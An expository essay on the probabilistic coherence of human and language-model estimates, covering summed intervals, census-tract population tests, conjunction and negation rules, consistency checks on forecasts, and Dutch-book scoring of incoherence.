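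Adding the 95% quantiles of several quantities can give a figure far above the 95% quantile of their sum. Hu and Kang forecast overnight trips in 76 regions of Australia for 28 successive quarters. The sum of the regions' 95% quantiles exceeded the national 95% quantile implied by the same forecasts, and the median excess was 160% of the width of the national 90% interval. The summed upper limit was therefore about four times as far above the central forecast as it should have been.

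However, adding the upper ends of ranges can understate the upper end of the total. Suppose a house may have two hidden faults, each with an independent 4% chance of being present and a $10,000 repair cost. The 95% quantile of each cost is zero, so the quantiles add up to zero. But the chance of at least one fault is nearly 8%, so the 95% quantile of the combined cost is $10,000. Hu and Kang use the same probabilities to illustrate this problem, which is a particular danger in estimates built from rare events.

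When distributions are skewed, adding the medians also generally gives the wrong median for the total. If each of the five items has a median of 100 and a 90% interval of 50 to 200, symmetrical on the log scale, the medians add up to 500, but the total has an expected value of about 546 and, if the costs are independent, a median of about 535.

A model's expected costs for the five items should add up to its expected total. The ends of its intervals should add up only if the costs move in lockstep, so a tester who always required this would mark correct answers wrong. A model can also get the total right but the interval's width wrong, or the reverse. It might give a total of 500, which matches its parts, but an interval of 400 to 600 even though the costs are independent, which makes the interval too wide. Another model might give an interval of the right width around a total of 620, which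 doesn't match its parts.

### How people combine uncertain quantities

Many people see no cancelling at all. In *Do People Understand the Benefit of Diversification?*, Reinholtz, Fernbach and de Langhe (2016) asked people to forecast what two portfolios would be worth in a year, one with stock from ten companies and the other from a single company. Each participant built a distribution by placing 100 balls in ten or eleven bins that stood for possible values. The researchers analyzed data from 1,500 people in five experiments, after excluding those who failed an attention check or did no better than chance on a financial literacy test.

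If the ten stocks are equally volatile and have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for sums gives the portfolio a standard deviation √(5.5/10) ≈ 0.74 times that of a single stock. Participants with average financial literacy expected the same standard deviation, 14.1%, for both portfolios. Of all participants, 51% gave the ten-stock portfolio the wider distribution, and 90% expected a smaller reduction than the formula gives. Participants one standard deviation above average in financial literacy did hardly better, expecting 13.2% for ten stocks and 13.7% for one, a reduction of 3% compared with the formula's 26%.

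Giving a ten-stock portfolio the same percentage range as a single stock is equivalent to adding up the ends of ten ranges. Reinholtz and colleagues suggest that people confuse the unpredictability of the individual stocks with that of the portfolio, so a collection of many unpredictable things feels very unpredictable. In a sixth experiment, the researchers named the stocks, comparing a portfolio of Amazon, Bank of America, Apple, Starbucks and Ford with one of those five chosen at random. Participants still saw no significant reduction in volatility, which is evidence against the explanation that they had imagined riskier companies in the ten-stock portfolio. In the version published in 2021, Reinholtz and colleagues again conclude that the average person sees no reduction.

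People also make the opposite mistake and treat related information as independent. Economists call this correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), people estimated an unknown number from the signals of four computers, each of which gave the number with some random error. One group saw the four signals separately. The other saw computer A's signal and three reports, each the average of A's signal and a different one of the other three. The second group could recover each of the other signals by doubling a report and subtracting A's signal. Averaging the four numbers on the screen instead would give A's signal 62.5% of the weight rather than 25%, which makes the typical error about a third larger.

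Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0, for someone who had accounted for the overlap between the reports, to 1, for someone who had taken them at face value. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the averaged reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw separate signals. Tripling the stakes left the median almost unchanged, at 0.65, and people didn't improve over ten rounds. A statistical model with two types of people put about 17% of those who saw the averaged reports close to 0 and the rest around 0.8. In a simpler version of the task the median fell to 0, so most people can evidently account for the overlap when there is less to keep track of.

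Whether people account for a correlation also depends on how they learn about it. Laudenbach, Ungeheuer and Weber (2023) had people divide money between two assets. Participants ignored the correlation when they read a description of the joint probabilities, but when they drew sample outcomes from the two assets together, they adjusted their allocation to the correlation in the right direction.

A third error is the planning fallacy, in which people expect their own tasks to take less time than they do. In the best-known study, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Kruger and Evans (2004) found that listing the steps of a job, such as holiday shopping or formatting a document, reduced the error by making people's estimates longer.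 Listing the steps would change a coherent forecaster's expected time only if it reminded them of steps they had left out.

### Do a model's estimates for the parts match the whole?

The most thorough test of addition in language models uses populations instead of costs. The US Census Bureau divides each county into tracts, areas of roughly neighbourhood size, and most tracts into several block groups. A tract's population is exactly the sum of its block groups' populations. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models for the populations of tracts in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and, in separate conversations, for the population of each block group in those tracts. In every prompt, they gave the area's name and code, a point inside it and its land area, and told the model to give a best estimate rather than refuse.

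The residual for each tract is the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its own component judgments, as a percentage of the direct answer. The first study covered 30 tracts with 89 block groups and tested six models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, for nine settings in total. After averaging three runs, the median residual was 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7, the two main models, both at low effort. The other settings, which included GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranged from 12.6% to 21.4%. In the main models' worst tracts, the answers for the block groups added up to more than the direct answer for the tract, by 42% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 78% for Grok 4.7.

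Because a model's answers vary from run to run, some mismatch is expected by chance. To estimate how much, Shah and colleagues adjusted each model's average answers until they added up, added the run-to-run variation back, and measured the residual in 1,000 simulations. The median simulated residual was about 5% or 6% for the two main models, and no simulation produced a residual as large as the models' actual ones. More reasoning made GPT-6.1 Sol's answers more repeatable but no more coherent. Its residual was 12.0% at low effort, 12.6% at medium and 13.4% at high.

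A second study, with a plan fixed before any model answered, covered 300 tracts and 964 block groups and compared the answers with exact counts from the 2020 census. The median residuals for population were 16.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 17.7% for GPT-6 Luna and 27.2% for GPT-5.4. These are higher than in the first study partly because the sample included tracts with only one block group and tracts with six or seven, where the mismatch was largest. The median difference between the sum of the block groups and the direct answer for the tract followed a clear pattern:

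| Block groups in the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

A tract with only one block group has the same people and land as that block group. Calling it a block group instead of a tract lowered the estimate by 17% to 29%.

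Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' estimates staying too close to a typical size. When one block group had ten times the population of another, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates differed by a factor of about 4 and Grok 4.7's by about 2.2. If a model estimates every block group near the typical block-group population, the sum grows with the number of block groups, while its estimate for the whole tract stays near the typical tract population. The 60 tracts with a single block group had a median population of 1,526. When asked about them as block groups, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a median estimate of 1,228, almost the same as the median for all block groups in the county (1,218).

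Moving an uncertain estimate towards a typical value is good statistical practice, and the models did not move theirs too far. In eight of the nine settings, their estimates still differed from one another by more than their accuracy justified. Shah and colleagues also fitted simple regressions that estimated one area at a time from the information in the prompts, and most of these had residuals of 12% to 17%, similar to those of the better models. The test is therefore stricter than the rules of probability. A careful statistician who had only the prompts would also fail it, because the prompt for a tract doesn't give the number of block groups. A mismatch shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not that a model's beliefs contradict one another.

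Missing information can't be the full explanation, though. When the researchers stated the number of block groups, the residual fell from 12.0% to 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 17.2% to 12.0% for GPT-6 Luna, but it rose from 15.3% to 19.8% for GPT-5.4. Quoting the model's own answer for the tract in each block-group question helped none of the three. GPT-5.4 divided the quoted total by about three, however many block groups there were. Skewed distributions can't explain the residual either. If the models were reporting medians of skewed distributions, the sums would tend to fall short of the total, but sums of many block groups came out too high.

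Coherent answers were not always accurate. For one tract in Chicago Lawn, GPT-6.1 Sol's population estimates for the block groups added up to 3,354 and its direct estimate for the tract was 3,218, a residual of 4%, but the actual population was 5,631. Multiplying each area's land area by the county's average population density gives estimates that add up exactly, but their median error for tracts was 62%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, larger residuals generally went with larger errors across the nine settings.

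The researchers tried several fixes. In one, they asked for estimates for a tract and all its block groups in a single conversation. The block-group estimates then added up to the tract estimate almost every time, because the models chose a total and divided it, often in proportion to land area. But in four of the five settings tested this way, the block-group estimates became less accurate. Averaging the direct tract estimate with the sum of the block-group estimates, then scaling the block-group estimates to match that average, worked better. This is a simple form of reconciliation, which statisticians use to make forecasts at different levels agree. It lowered the error for tracts in all nine settings, by 2.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

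The second study suggests that ignoring the direct answer may be better still. On tracts set aside for comparing methods, replacing GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer for each tract with the sum of its block-group estimates reduced its typical error from about 20% to 14%. Averaging twelve direct answers made almost no difference, so the gain came from asking about the parts, not just from asking more often. Shah and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because their plan had not singled out this method in advance.

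### Groups of people

The same check works for percentages if each group is weighted by its share of the population. If 60% of the adults in a town own their homes, and 70% of owners and 40% of renters support a new tram line, then support among all adults must be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. This is the law of total probability. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) applied it to models that stand in for survey respondents. It compared, for example, a model's answers for men with the weighted average of its answers for men of each religion, and found that the two didn't match.

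Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, took this further by repeatedly dividing a population in two. The models' estimates broke the law of total probability. When the models answered as members of a described group, their combined estimates for the smaller groups often matched real data better than their direct estimate for the whole population. Wolf and colleagues call this the macro fallacy.

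For both populations and opinions, adding up the parts tended to work better than asking for the whole. It would be reasonable to estimate the cost of a kitchen this way, but the table above suggests a risk. If a model pulls the cost of each item towards that of a typical item, listing the work as twenty small jobs will give a higher total than listing it as three large ones, so the total will depend on how the person asking divides the work. Longer lists also tend to produce larger totals when people estimate, but probably because the lists remind them of steps they had forgotten. Forgotten steps would not make the sum of one or two parts too low.

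### Models' forecasts of their own working time

Researchers can test models for a counterpart to the planning fallacy by asking a model how long it will take over a task and then timing it. So far, models have mostly overestimated, whereas people who commit the planning fallacy underestimate. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, that took them between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models underestimated, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration, but their estimates had no significant correlation with how long the tasks took.

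*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models as agents on 222 tasks, some of which take hours, and gave them the tools to complete each one. Their forecasts were too high for 83% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% with GPT-6 Astra and 63% with Claude Fable 5.1. The average overestimate was about threefold for Sol, 1.4-fold for Astra and 1.3-fold for Fable 5.1. Individual forecasts were less accurate than these averages suggest, and were typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

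A model can't observe its own speed, which depends on the hardware that runs it, and as Garikaparthi points out, it has read a great deal about how long tasks take people. An estimate based on human speeds will be too long for a machine even if it is too short for a human, so these experiments don't show that models are cautious planners. They leave open whether a model underestimates how long builders need to refit a kitchen. Neither study compared a forecast for a whole task with forecasts for its steps, so neither shows whether a model's time estimates add up or how listing the steps would affect them.

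### A test for intervals

All these studies of models asked for single figures. No published test appears to have asked a model for intervals on both the parts and the total, though two come close. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for rough estimates that tells the model to give a low and a high value for each factor it is unsure of. But the model then combines only the middle values, so its answer is a single number without bounds. In FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues ask for an interval on the answer but not on the factors behind it.

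The missing test is not hard to build. A tester would ask for a 90% interval for each part and for the total, each in a fresh conversation, and compute

R = width of the total's interval / √(sum of the squared widths of the parts' intervals)

R is 1 if the model combined the parts as if they were independent. For n parts of equal width, the formula for sums gives R² = 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so we can solve for ρ, the correlation between parts that the model's answers imply. For the five kitchen items, each with an interval of 80 to 120, the denominator of R is √(5 × 40²) ≈ 89.

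| Interval for the total | R | Implied correlation | A human error that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 to 545 | 1.0 | 0 | Neglecting correlation, if the costs are related |
| 423 to 577 | 1.7 | 0.5 | |
| 400 to 600 | 2.2 | 1 | Adding the ends, if the costs are not in lockstep |
| 380 to 620 | 2.7 | 1.55 (impossible) | Thinking that more items mean more uncertainty |

No correlation can exceed 1, so for bell-shaped costs an R above √5 ≈ 2.2 is incoherent regardless of the facts about the kitchen. Below that limit, R alone doesn't show whether the answer is right. When the parts' intervals differ in width, the implied correlation is (W² − S) / (T² − S), where W is the width of the total's interval, S is the sum of the parts' squared widths, and T is the sum of their widths. If one item is much more uncertain than the others, R barely depends on the correlation, so the parts should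 have similar widths. For products, the tester would measure all widths on the log scale.

R separates poor combining from overprecision, at least when the overprecision is uniform. If a model's intervals for the parts and the total are all half as wide as they should be, R stays the same. But if the intervals for totals are too narrow by a larger factor than those for parts, R will be too low and the model will seem to neglect correlation. *QuantSightBench* found lower coverage for large numbers than for small ones, which gives some reason to worry about this. Expressing the costs in hundreds or thousands of dollars would keep the numbers small.

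To check whether the implied correlation is sensible, the tester could give the model the same five ranges with two different stories. In one, five tradespeople work in separate rooms, and each bill depends on what that person finds behind the wall. In the other, a single contractor does all the work at an hourly rate still to be negotiated. R should be close to 1 in the first story and close to 2.2 in the second. A model that gives the same range for the total in both has ignored how the costs are related, even if its range is right for one of them. The comparison would also detect the habit of putting 20% either way on everything, which the basic test can't distinguish from a belief in perfect correlation.

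A third version could replace the stories with itemised bills from thirty past jobs, in which the costs either rise together or don't. The experiment by Laudenbach and colleagues suggests that people would do better with bills like these than with a description. Comparing the versions could show whether models do too.

The tester would need many repetitions, because small errors in width greatly change the implied correlation. If the correct correlation is 0.5 and the model's interval for the total is 10% too wide, the implied correlation becomes 0.66. The tester could use the simulations that Shah and colleagues used for populations to show how much R would vary by chance in a model that combined its intervals perfectly.

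The tester should also run the two stories with and without a code-execution tool. A program that draws the five costs independently will give an R of 1 for both stories.

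## Testing probability rules between linked questions

Someone refitting a kitchen may also ask a model how likely the job is to run over budget, or to finish before June. The answer is a single probability instead of a range, and a tester can compare it with the model's answers to related questions. This is easier than checking ranges, because the rules below hold no matter how the costs are correlated.

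### The rules

- An event and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1. If the chance of going over budget is 30%, the chance of staying within it is 70%.
- Two events together are no likelier than either one alone. The chance that the wiring and the plumbing both overrun can't exceed the chance that the wiring does.
- The parts of an event sum to the whole. If the job must finish in May, in June or later, the three chances add up to 100%.
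- A stricter condition is no likelier than a looser one. An overrun of more than $10,000 can't be likelier than an overrun of more than $5,000.

Testers also apply the last rule to evidence. If one good reference makes a builder more likely to finish on time, three good references shouldn't make it less likely. Pieces of evidence can interact, so this version isn't a law of probability. Thirty glowing references, for example, might look suspicious. A reversal therefore counts against a model only if the extra evidence plainly points one way.

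### How people break the rules

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to rank several statements about a woman called Linda by probability. They described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and said she had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. In some versions of the experiment, more than 80% of subjects ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

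Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, review later experiments that tried to rule out misunderstandings. Some subjects may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When researchers offered that as a separate option, or had people bet on the statements, the error rate typically fell to between 10% and 50%. The fallacy also occurs where resemblance can't explain it, for example in bets on one-off future events. But most conjunctions don't produce it, and it is most common when one part is unlikely and the other likely, as with Linda.

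Tversky and Derek Koehler described a related set of errors in 1994. On average, people's probabilities for an event and its negation sum to about 100%. But when three or more outcomes cover all the possibilities, people's probabilities for them sum to more than 100%, and the excess grows with the number of outcomes. People also judge an event more probable when its description names its parts. Tversky and Koehler suggested that naming the parts draws attention to ways the event could happen. They needed a separate assumption to explain why the probabilities for an event and its negation still sum to about 100%.

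### Correct probabilities plus noise

Costello and Watts argue that people could follow the rules of probability and still make all these errors. Suppose someone estimates how often kitchens go over budget by recalling past jobs and counting the overruns, but misreads each memory with a small probability d. If the true share is P, the average estimate will be

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d(1 − 2P)

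With d = 0.1, a true probability of 5% becomes 14% on average, 95% becomes 86%, and 50% stays the same. The noise pulls estimates towards 50% because, when an event is rare, there are many more "no"s to misread as "yes" than "yes"s to misread as "no".

For an event and its negation, the two pulls are equal and opposite, so the estimates still sum to 100%. But when an event is split into several parts, the estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole. Suppose the true chance of an overrun is 40%, and there are four possible causes, each with a 10% chance, of which only one can occur. The average estimate is 18% for each cause, or 72% in total, but 42% for an overrun as a whole. With n parts, the excess is (n − 1)d. Similarly, in the population estimates for Chicago, pulling each small area towards a typical size made the sum grow with the number of areas.

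The conjunction fallacy comes from the scatter of individual estimates. If the plumbing nearly always overruns when the wiring does, the chance that both overrun is almost equal to the chance that the wiring does. Random errors will then make the estimate for both higher than the estimate for the wiring in nearly half of cases. The rate can't exceed half in this simple model, so the model doesn't explain the 80% rate in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts attribute the difference to confusing features of the original task.

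They tested the idea with a combination of estimates in which the noise should cancel out:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Two estimates are added and two subtracted, so the pull towards the middle should cancel out on average. When people's estimates were combined this way, the average was close to zero, even though the individual estimates were biased. In combinations with one more addition than subtraction, such as P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B), the noise should leave an average excess of d. With two more additions than subtractions, the excess should be 2d.

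A rival account, the Bayesian sampler, produces the same averages without any misreading. In this model, people recall N cases, add β imaginary cases of "yes" and β of "no", and then work out the share of "yes". The average estimate is (NP + β)/(N + 2β). With eight real cases and one imaginary case of each kind, this is 0.8P + 0.1, the same as misreading one memory in ten would give. But here the pull towards the middle is reasonable caution, because someone who has seen eight kitchens finished within budget shouldn't conclude that overruns never happen.

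### GPT-4's answers

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, computed the same combinations for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics, and asked separately for the probability of each event and of the pair joined by "and", "or" and "not". The models had to reply with only a number.

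The averages deviated from zero in the same way people's do. The deviations were small when additions and subtractions balanced, larger with one extra addition, and larger still with two. Models with more parameters deviated less. When models were asked the same question repeatedly, their answers varied most for probabilities near 50%, as people's do. The Bayesian sampler predicts this pattern, whereas the simplest noise account predicts the same variation for every event.

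The resemblance is weaker evidence of a human-like process than it looks. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a person who answered 50% to every question would deviate in the same way. A model that had learned to avoid extreme answers would too. The results show that these models' probabilities leaned towards 50%, but they don't show why. All four models are also now well out of date.

### Checking forecasts systematically

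The combinations above need hand-picked events. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the process, extending a smaller 2023 study. They started with 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. A model then wrote the negation of each question and combined pairs of questions using "and", "or" and "given that".

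The researchers had a model score 2,000 possible question pairs for relevance and kept the best 200 for each rule, because random pairs would have produced absurd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected sets with faulty logic, such as those where a question and its supposed negation didn't cover every possible outcome. The forecasting model then answered every question separately.

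Paleka and colleagues scored each set of answers by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make by betting against them. They counted a set as a violation if it scored at least as high as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The same size of error scores higher when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. For example, giving 89% to an event and 1% to its negation also misses a total of 100% by ten points, but it scores more than five times as high. OpenAI's o1-mini, a new reasoning model at the time, violated the negation rule on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles.

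The events had already happened, so the researchers could compare inconsistency with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. The most informative rule was the one for conditional probabilities:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Across forecasters, violations of the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, so violations of the conditional rule gave information about forecasting performance that general ability did not. But the forecasters came from only eight models, so the exact correlations may not hold for other models.

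The difference between the rules may arise because testing the negation rule can't reveal a bias towards 50%, which a forecaster with little information may well have. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies the negation rule perfectly but fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one probability rule. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on that rule, but they did not reliably become more consistent on the other rules or more accurate.

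### Everyday events and ladders of evidence

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models from eight providers 60 short scenarios with no stated probabilities. In one scenario, a student who has attended most classes but feels unsure of some topics is about to take an exam. Cho and Koshiyama asked separately for the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student doesn't.

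For 14 of the models, the two answers summed to more than 100% on average, from 104.2% for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash. The average sum was 94.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a scenario stated the probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the answers summed to exactly 100%. This agrees with Potash's finding that incoherence appears mainly when models have to come up with the numbers themselves.

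Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism when a model's stated chances of success and failure add up to more than 100%, because the stated chance of success is then higher than the chance of failure implies. But the stated chance of failure is also higher than the chance of success implies. GPT-5.4-mini gave success an average chance of about 57% and failure about 56%, which looks more like a tendency to favour whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama themselves describe this model as inflating both.

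They also tested five models on conjunctions. In English, three never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. With only ten sets of events, 5% is probably a single violation.

The same models did much worse on the evidence version of the ordering rule. Cho and Koshiyama gave them scenarios with four steps of increasingly strong evidence and checked whether their probabilities moved steadily in the right direction. Random answers would go the wrong way in about half of the comparisons. The models' answers did so in 28% to 33% of comparisons in English, and the rate reached 47% for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese.

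Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training fixes single-step rules more easily than consistent reasoning over several steps. Alternatively, many of the steps may have been small. If a step should raise the probability by only two points, ordinary variation between answers will often reverse it. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded strongly to single sentences of evidence: a favourable sentence raised their estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. A tester could separate the two explanations by measuring how far apart the top and bottom of each ladder are before counting reversals in between.

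### A model built to give probabilities

Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Software can act on these probabilities directly, for example by passing a case to a person when the probability is too low. Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. Some items asked whether a research summary's answer to a medical question was yes, no or inconclusive.

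For each label X, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a sum of 1 by 0.064, compared with 0.293 or 0.122, depending on the method, for Qwen on the same 480 pairs. Random variation between identical requests would account for a miss of only about 0.013. Jev's errors were largest where it was least sure.

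Exactly one of the three labels applies, so coherent answers must average 1/3 for "is it X?" and 2/3 for "is it Y or Z?", whichever labels are correct. Jev averaged 0.380 and 0.624. The noise formula with d = 0.14 gives 0.380 and 0.620, so a single shift towards 0.5 explains both averages almost exactly. It also explains why Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. But the formula fails for "is it not X?", where it again gives 0.620 but Jev averaged 0.674 because something about the negative wording raised the answers.

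Nothing similar works for Qwen's first-token probabilities. They averaged 0.238 for single labels, which is further from 0.5 than 1/3 is, and the probabilities of the three labels summed to only 0.71. In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen in effect answered "no" to both a statement and its negation.

Ordering errors were rarer in this test, which used the strictly logical version of the rule. If the label is Y, it is not X, so "Y" can't be more likely than "not X". Jev broke this rule by more than five percentage points in 8.4% of checks and Qwen in 14.5%.

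Some of these errors may come from sensitivity to wording rather than faulty logic. Li and colleagues did not include a control that reworded questions without changing their meaning. Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average, about the size of its negation error.

### When the test is too famous

The Linda problem appears in many textbooks, so a model may reproduce the answer from memory without being able to apply the rule. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev which was more probable, that a person had a certain occupation or that the person had that occupation and belonged to an activist group. They ran the original task 500 times and an edited version 500 times, reversing the order of the two answers halfway through each set. Jev answered correctly every time on the original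 and incorrectly every time on the edited version, where it gave the wrong answer a probability of about 97%.

The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios and gave each one to Jev 500 times. Jev gave the wrong answer 54% of the time overall, but was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. In two others, accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the order of the answers changed. Repeating a question therefore adds little information, and the useful sample is closer to 30 than to 15,000. A tester using only the original task would have reported perfect performance from 500 answers, with a very narrow margin of error.

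Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove Jev had memorised the original. Their edited version might be harder for some other reason, and people's error rates also vary widely between conjunctions. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of memorisation in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. OpenAI's o1 solved 86.7% of the original puzzles but only 59.8% of the easy versions, and the newer o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%. In one altered puzzle, an island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. o1 correctly answered yes, but instead of giving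 this simple pairing, it worked through the much harder argument that solves the original puzzle.

Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. Every model they tested did better on these than on the versions that resembled the famous puzzle, and o1's accuracy on the 64 puzzles rose from 50% to 59%. The familiar wording had kept the models from solving some puzzles whose logic they could follow.

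Famous examples can mislead testers because a model may have memorised the answer. It can then pass the original Linda task without knowing the rule, or fail a version where a small change makes the memorised answer wrong, even though it knows the rule. Testers can avoid both problems by using many new scenarios in unfamiliar settings and presenting the answer options in both orders.

### Which human errors recur in models?

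Models still commit the conjunction fallacy, but not always as people do. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used questions that Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election, such as how likely Joe Biden was to win both Ohio and Missouri. They had GPT-5 answer in the role of each of 553 participants, matched for age, gender, education and region. People sometimes rated a conjunction as more likely than both of its parts. When GPT-5 made this error, it rated the conjunction above only one part. It made similar errors with "or", rating "A or B" as less likely than one event but never less likely than both.

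People and models differ more on negation. People's probabilities for an event and its negation usually sum to about 100% on average, as both the noise account and the Bayesian sampler predict. The participants in the election study were an exception, even though they gave the relevant answers close together. GPT-5's sums were almost exactly 100%, but it had probably seen the election results in training, which would make consistency easier. On the everyday scenarios in *OptimismBench*, the sums from its successor, GPT-5.4, averaged 110%.

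Noise that is equally likely to push either way can't produce a consistent error in one direction. Training seems to be one cause of such errors. Cho and Koshiyama compared chatbots with the raw models they were built from and found that the extra training lowered the sum by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models.

Jev and Qwen showed only some of the effects that splitting an event into parts has on people's probability estimates. Jev's probabilities for three labels added up to too much, as people's do, while Qwen's first-token probabilities added up to too little. People also give "Y or Z" a higher probability than "not X" when the two mean the same thing, but Jev gave it a probability 5 points lower and Qwen 6 points lower. Listing the possible causes of an overrun in a single question would therefore raise most people's estimates,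 but might lower a model's.

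## Scoring a whole set of forecasts and changing how the questions are asked

A set of answers can pass every check on pairs and still be inconsistent as a whole. Suppose someone asks a model, in four separate conversations, how likely the kitchen is to be finished in May, in June, in July, or after July, and the model answers 30% each time. Any two or three of these answers are compatible, since even three sum to only 90%, but all four sum to 120%, and the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other can't total more than 100%.

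Simple checks may also reveal fewer inconsistencies as models improve. Each of the recent models that Potash tested typically gave probabilities for the possible states of an unknown fact that summed to within 0.02 of 1, but the models' answers to more complicated related questions still disagreed.

### Betting against the answers

The standard way to check all the answers at once comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 treated probabilities as prices for bets. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a statement and its negation, and so pays $1.02 for two tickets that together pay exactly $1. A bettor could use the kitchen forecasts the same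 way, selling the model a ticket on each of the four finishing dates for a total of $1.20 and paying out $1 no matter when the job was finished.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. According to de Finetti's theorem, a Dutch book exists if and only if no single probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If one distribution fits all the prices, every ticket and every combination of tickets breaks even on average under that distribution. A combination that breaks even on average can't make money in every outcome. The other half makes the theorem useful for testing. If no distribution fits the prices, some combination of bets makes money in every outcome. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, concludes that if a search over all possible bets finds no guaranteed profit, no other test of coherence can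 show that the same answers are incoherent.

Checking forecasts in pairs is like betting against them when you can combine only two tickets. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that a bettor who can combine three will catch at least as much incoherence, and so on up to the full set. However, searching the full set can take a lot of computation. For events with arbitrary logical connections, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. One reason is that 20 unrelated yes-or-no events can turn out in over a million ways. Testers can avoid this by building all their events from a few basic outcomes.

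### How much a bettor could win

Andrews and Sarkar measure the incoherence of a set of forecasts by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. They first list the atoms, which are the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish. The kitchen questions have four: May, June, July and later. The bettor then chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with negative stakes for bets against it. If pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 when atom j makes the event happen and 0 otherwise, the bettor's profit in atom j is Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The score is

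score = max over stakes b of [ min over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the bettor picks the stakes that make it as large as possible. Total stakes are limited because otherwise doubling every bet would double the profit. Finding the best stakes is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

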